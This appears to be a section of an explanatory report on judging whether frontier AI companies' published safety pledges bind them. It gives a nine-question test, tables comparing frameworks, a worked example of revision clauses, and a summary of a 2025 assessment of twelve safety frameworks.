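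A better test would compare Anthropic's share price with those of similar companies after an unexpected change to one pledge, on a day with little other news. Anthropic has no close comparison yet because its main rival, OpenAI, is still private. OpenAI may list in 2027, which would let investors choose between two frontier developers with different safety rules. But the companies would differ in so many other ways that share prices alone would still be weak evidence of how investors value those rules.

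## How to test whether a published pledge binds

A buyer of Anthropic's shares can sue over a false statement in the prospectus, but most safety pledges never appear in one, so readers have to judge from the wording how firmly a company has committed itself. A revision clause alone doesn't show how firm a pledge is, because all twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 contain terms for updating. Only nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. Readers also have to look at what the company promised, how it can change the promise, and who can object.

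### Nine questions

1. *Does the company promise a definite act?* Nobody can prove that a company broke a promise to take safety seriously. A good answer contains "will" or "will not", followed by something an investigator could confirm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give an example of how a small edit can change the answer. In its draft of February 2025, xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" of certain threats, but by August it had written "we may notify".

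2. *Can outsiders see the trigger?* If only the company knows when a duty begins, it can ignore the duty without anyone finding out. A date is the easiest trigger to see, and a score on a public test is the next best. Magic, as METR quotes it, promised a full set of danger tests once a model scored above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a public coding benchmark. A threshold of "meaningful uplift" leaves the judgement to the company.

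3. *Who can change the text, and can anyone outside management refuse?* Executives who want to release a model are badly placed to veto a change that would let them do it. A good answer names a body that can refuse and whose members management can't remove. Names help because outsiders then know whom to ask. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in its framework of February 2025, and in September replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".

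4. *Does the company give notice before a change takes effect?* Notice lets staff, customers and officials object while the old rule still applies. A good answer gives a number of days and promises a changelog with the old wording beside the new.

5. *Can the company change the rule after a model has met its trigger?* The good answer is no, at least for changes that weaken the rule. Otherwise the company can look at the test result first and then decide whether to be bound by it.

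6. *Does the duty depend on rivals?* Outsiders can rarely measure a rival's abilities or safeguards, so they can't tell whether such a duty applies. A good answer makes the duty stand alone, or ties it to a public event. The dependence may be hidden in a definition. Meta's 2025 threshold covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a rival's release of an equally capable model could have taken Meta's own model below it.

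7. *Who has standing to complain?* Standing is the legal right to bring a complaint. Rost argues that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. A good answer is a regulator, a party to a contract, or an independent body with a written right to sue. Staff channels are useful but weaker, because the company hears the complaint itself. In March 2026 Anthropic published wider reporting rules that also let employees ask informally about possible violations.

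8. *What remedy exists?* A right to complain deters little if winning changes nothing. A good answer is an order that stops the release or restores the safeguard, or a payment larger than the company's gain. OpenAI promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" on reports from staff that it substantiates, but it decides what is proportional.

9. *Does anyone independent check compliance?* *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) separates compliance reviews, which examine whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework is good enough. A good answer to this question is a compliance review by an outsider who can see internal records and publish the findings freely. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

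### The cases compared

The table applies the questions to the strictest promise in each document. "Yes" is always the answer that binds the company more tightly.

| Section and document | Definite act | Visible trigger | Outside veto | Advance notice | Fixed once triggered | Independent of rivals | Who can complain | Remedy | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: duty to delay, version 3.4 | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No | Staff, internally | Internal only | Partly |
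| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: limits on release, 2025 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Staff, internally | Internal only | Partly |
| Google's weapons pledge: the 2018 list | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Nobody | None | No |
| Joint pledges to governments: Seoul, 2024 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Nobody | None | No |
| California's SB 53: a framework published under it | Varies | Partly | No | No | No | Varies | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
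| Consumer-protection law: Gateway's privacy policy | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | FTC | Order and repayment | No |
| Contracts and settlements: OpenAI's memorandum with California | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Attorney general | Court order | Partly |
| Anthropic's share prospectus: statements of fact | No | No | Text is final | Text is final | Yes | Yes | Share buyers | Damages | Partly |

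Some of these grades are debatable. For example, Anthropic's board can vote down a change, but the founders' votes elect three of its seven directors, so a stricter reader might change "Partly" to "No". If a court held that SB 53 covers the voluntary policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, both would gain an outside complainant and a remedy, but their other grades would stay the same.

The voluntary texts and SB 53 let a company change a rule without advance notice, and let it do so after a model has met the trigger. None of the eight documents has a trigger that outsiders can fully see. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in the 2023 White House commitments, where the public could verify only the promise on public reporting.

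The cases differ most on enforcement. Outsiders have a remedy only where a statute created one or an official negotiated one, as California's attorney general did with OpenAI. None of the companies voluntarily gave outsiders a right to enforce its pledge.

### Legal force and strength of content

In its 2018 list, Google promised a specific act regardless of what rivals did, but nobody could enforce the promise. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was even more demanding, and nobody outside the company could enforce it either.

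A pledge can be enforceable and still require very little of the company. In August 2025 xAI addressed the protection of its models in a single statement, saying it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". SB 53 can require a company to comply with such a statement, but an attorney general would struggle to prove a breach without knowing which standards the company meant.

Both qualities matter. Suppose one company has a legal duty to hold a safety meeting before each release, always complies, and thereby prevents 2 per cent of serious accidents. Another makes an unenforceable promise of outside testing, which would prevent 50 per cent if always kept. If the company keeps the promise 60 per cent of the time, it prevents 30 per cent of serious accidents (0.6 × 0.5), 15 times the first company's share. But if commercial pressure cuts its compliance to 4 per cent, it prevents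 only 2 per cent, the same as the first company.

### One pledge with four endings

Suppose an AI company publishes this pledge:

> Before we release a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help, an outside firm will spend 30 days trying to defeat the model's safeguards, and we will publish the firm's report. We may update these commitments at any time.

The first sentence does well because it promises a definite act that doesn't depend on rivals. Anyone can see a release and look for the report, which would show that testing took place. But the company decides which models are capable enough to need testing, and nobody independent would check the ones it judged too weak.

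The last sentence undoes much of this. If the company finds on 1 March that its new model can break into such networks, it can delete the pledge on 2 March and release the model on 3 March. Nobody can refuse the change, and the pledge gives nobody a right to complain. A regulator might have a case if the company skipped the test while the pledge was still on its website, but here the company deleted the pledge first.

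**A changelog with 30 days' notice.** The company could replace the last sentence with "We may change these commitments 30 days after publishing the new text and a changelog showing every difference." A change announced on 1 March would then take effect on 31 March, by which time the outside firm could have finished its work. Dropping the test would save no time, so the company would have less reason to do it unless it expected a bad report. It could still give notice earlier, during training, if the first results looked worrying. In the cost model, this wording raises p, the chance that people notice, but the company can still make the change if it is willing to take the criticism.

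**Consent of an independent body.** The sentence could instead read "We may change these commitments only with the written consent of a review board whose members we cannot appoint or remove." Someone outside management could then refuse a change. The public still gets no notice, because the board could consent privately on 2 March and the company could release the model the next day. If the board's veto appears only on a web page, the company might delete that sentence along with the rest. A contract or the company's charter could give the board a right to enforce its veto in court, which would also improve the answers on standing and remedy.

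The third version is "We may change these commitments at any time, but no change will weaken them for a model already in training." The company can no longer drop the test for a model after seeing what that model can do. The promise also rules out its own removal while a model is in training, because deleting it would weaken the commitments for that model. The company could still drop the test for its next model the day before training began, but it wouldn't yet know whether that model would need testing. The company would have to define when training starts and whether a modified version of an old model counts as a new one.

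| Question | "At any time" | Changelog and 30 days' notice | Consent of an independent body | No weakening during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside veto | No | No | **Yes** | No |
| Advance notice | No | **Yes** | No | No |
| Fixed once triggered | No | **Partly** | **Partly** | **Yes** |
| Who can complain | Nobody | Nobody | **The body, if a contract or charter allows it** | Nobody |
| Remedy | None | None | **Court order, on the same condition** | None |

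The answers on the definite act, the visible trigger, rivals and independent checks stay the same in every version.

The third ending probably achieves the most relative to how much it restricts the company, because it closes the worst gap and still lets the company correct a bad rule for future models. But outsiders would have to trust the company to honour it. A company that wanted to be believed could adopt all three endings and let changes that strengthen the pledge take effect immediately.

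### The December 2025 assessment of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

- how a company identifies risks
- how it analyses them and decides what is acceptable
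- how it reduces them
- how it governs these decisions

Each framework received a score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, where 0 meant the company didn't mention the subject and 100 meant it met the highest standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, two others reviewed the scores, and the team published its reasons for all 780 of them.

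The median framework scored 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and G42 with 24, though SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent. The researchers describe their standard as aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

They also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion. This score can exceed every company's own. For example, if two criteria are weighted equally, a company that scores 90 and 10 averages 50, and another that scores 10 and 50 averages 30. A company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 90 and 50, and average 70.

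The gap between the best practices combined and the median score was widest in governance, at 75 per cent against 20. Companies could close much of it by copying one another. For example, G42 had a dedicated risk committee of senior managers, which most of the others lacked. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined would score only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods to copy.

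The scores have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They measure what a company wrote, so a careful company with a thin document can score below a careless one with a full document. They also record whether a company describes a process, so a company can get credit for a detailed capability threshold that is set too high. The ranking also depends on the evidence used. Meta finished one point above Google DeepMind here, but the Future of Life Institute, which looked at much more than the frameworks, graded Google DeepMind higher.

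Above all, the scores can't show whether a company will keep a commitment in place under pressure. The researchers gave four companies, including Anthropic, 50 per cent for their policies on halting development, the highest score on that criterion. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which contained a firm promise to pause that the company removed soon afterwards, in February 2026. xAI received the same score, although it had written only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily.

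Promises that are easier to keep seem to last longer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that procedural commitments in the first version of Anthropic's policy, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, stayed in versions 2.0 to 2.2. Version 3.4 still includes the officer. Keeping such a post is far easier for a company than stopping work on a model, so a company can keep many of a framework's commitments while dropping the most important one.

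### How to check a revision

The first step is to find dated copies of the old and new texts. Some companies keep past versions online, and web archives hold many pages that companies have since replaced. A reader who cares about a pledge should save a copy, because a link to the "current version" will lead to a different document after the next change.

A text-comparison program can then mark every difference. The company's own summary of the changes is a poor substitute. Google DeepMind announced its September 2025 version under the title "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework", but Stelling and colleagues found that it had also removed a number from the threshold for AI research. The old threshold gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, while the new one referred only to "historical rates". They also found that the new version introduced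 the comparison with competitors' risks.

The most important edits are often short. "Will" may become "may", a named body may become an "appropriate" one, or a deadline may disappear. Definitions and appendices need to be read as carefully as the main text. Anthropic, for example, twice reworded its definition of "highly capable", the term its duties to delay depend on.

A reader should open every document the company links to before accusing it of hiding something. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic's main version history didn't flag the dropped promise to define ASL-4 in advance. Obsolete later updated the article to clarify that a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did discuss the change.

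The last step is to compare the date of the change with the dates of the company's model releases. Anthropic's narrower security standard, for example, took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. Releases before the change matter too. In February 2025 xAI published draft capability thresholds, and in July it released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded them. xAI's final framework omitted the thresholds when it came out in August. xAI had not broken an adopted rule, because the thresholds were only a draft, but a reader who checked only the next release after August would have missed the connection.

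Revising a commitment shortly before a model release doesn't prove that the release motivated the change. If a company releases a major model every 60 days, a change made on a random day has a 13 per cent chance of falling in the eight days before a release (8 ÷ 60), and a 50 per cent chance of falling in the 30 days before one. A company that revised its rules for good reasons could answer suspicion about the timing by publishing the dates when its staff first proposed the change and when they first saw the model's test results.
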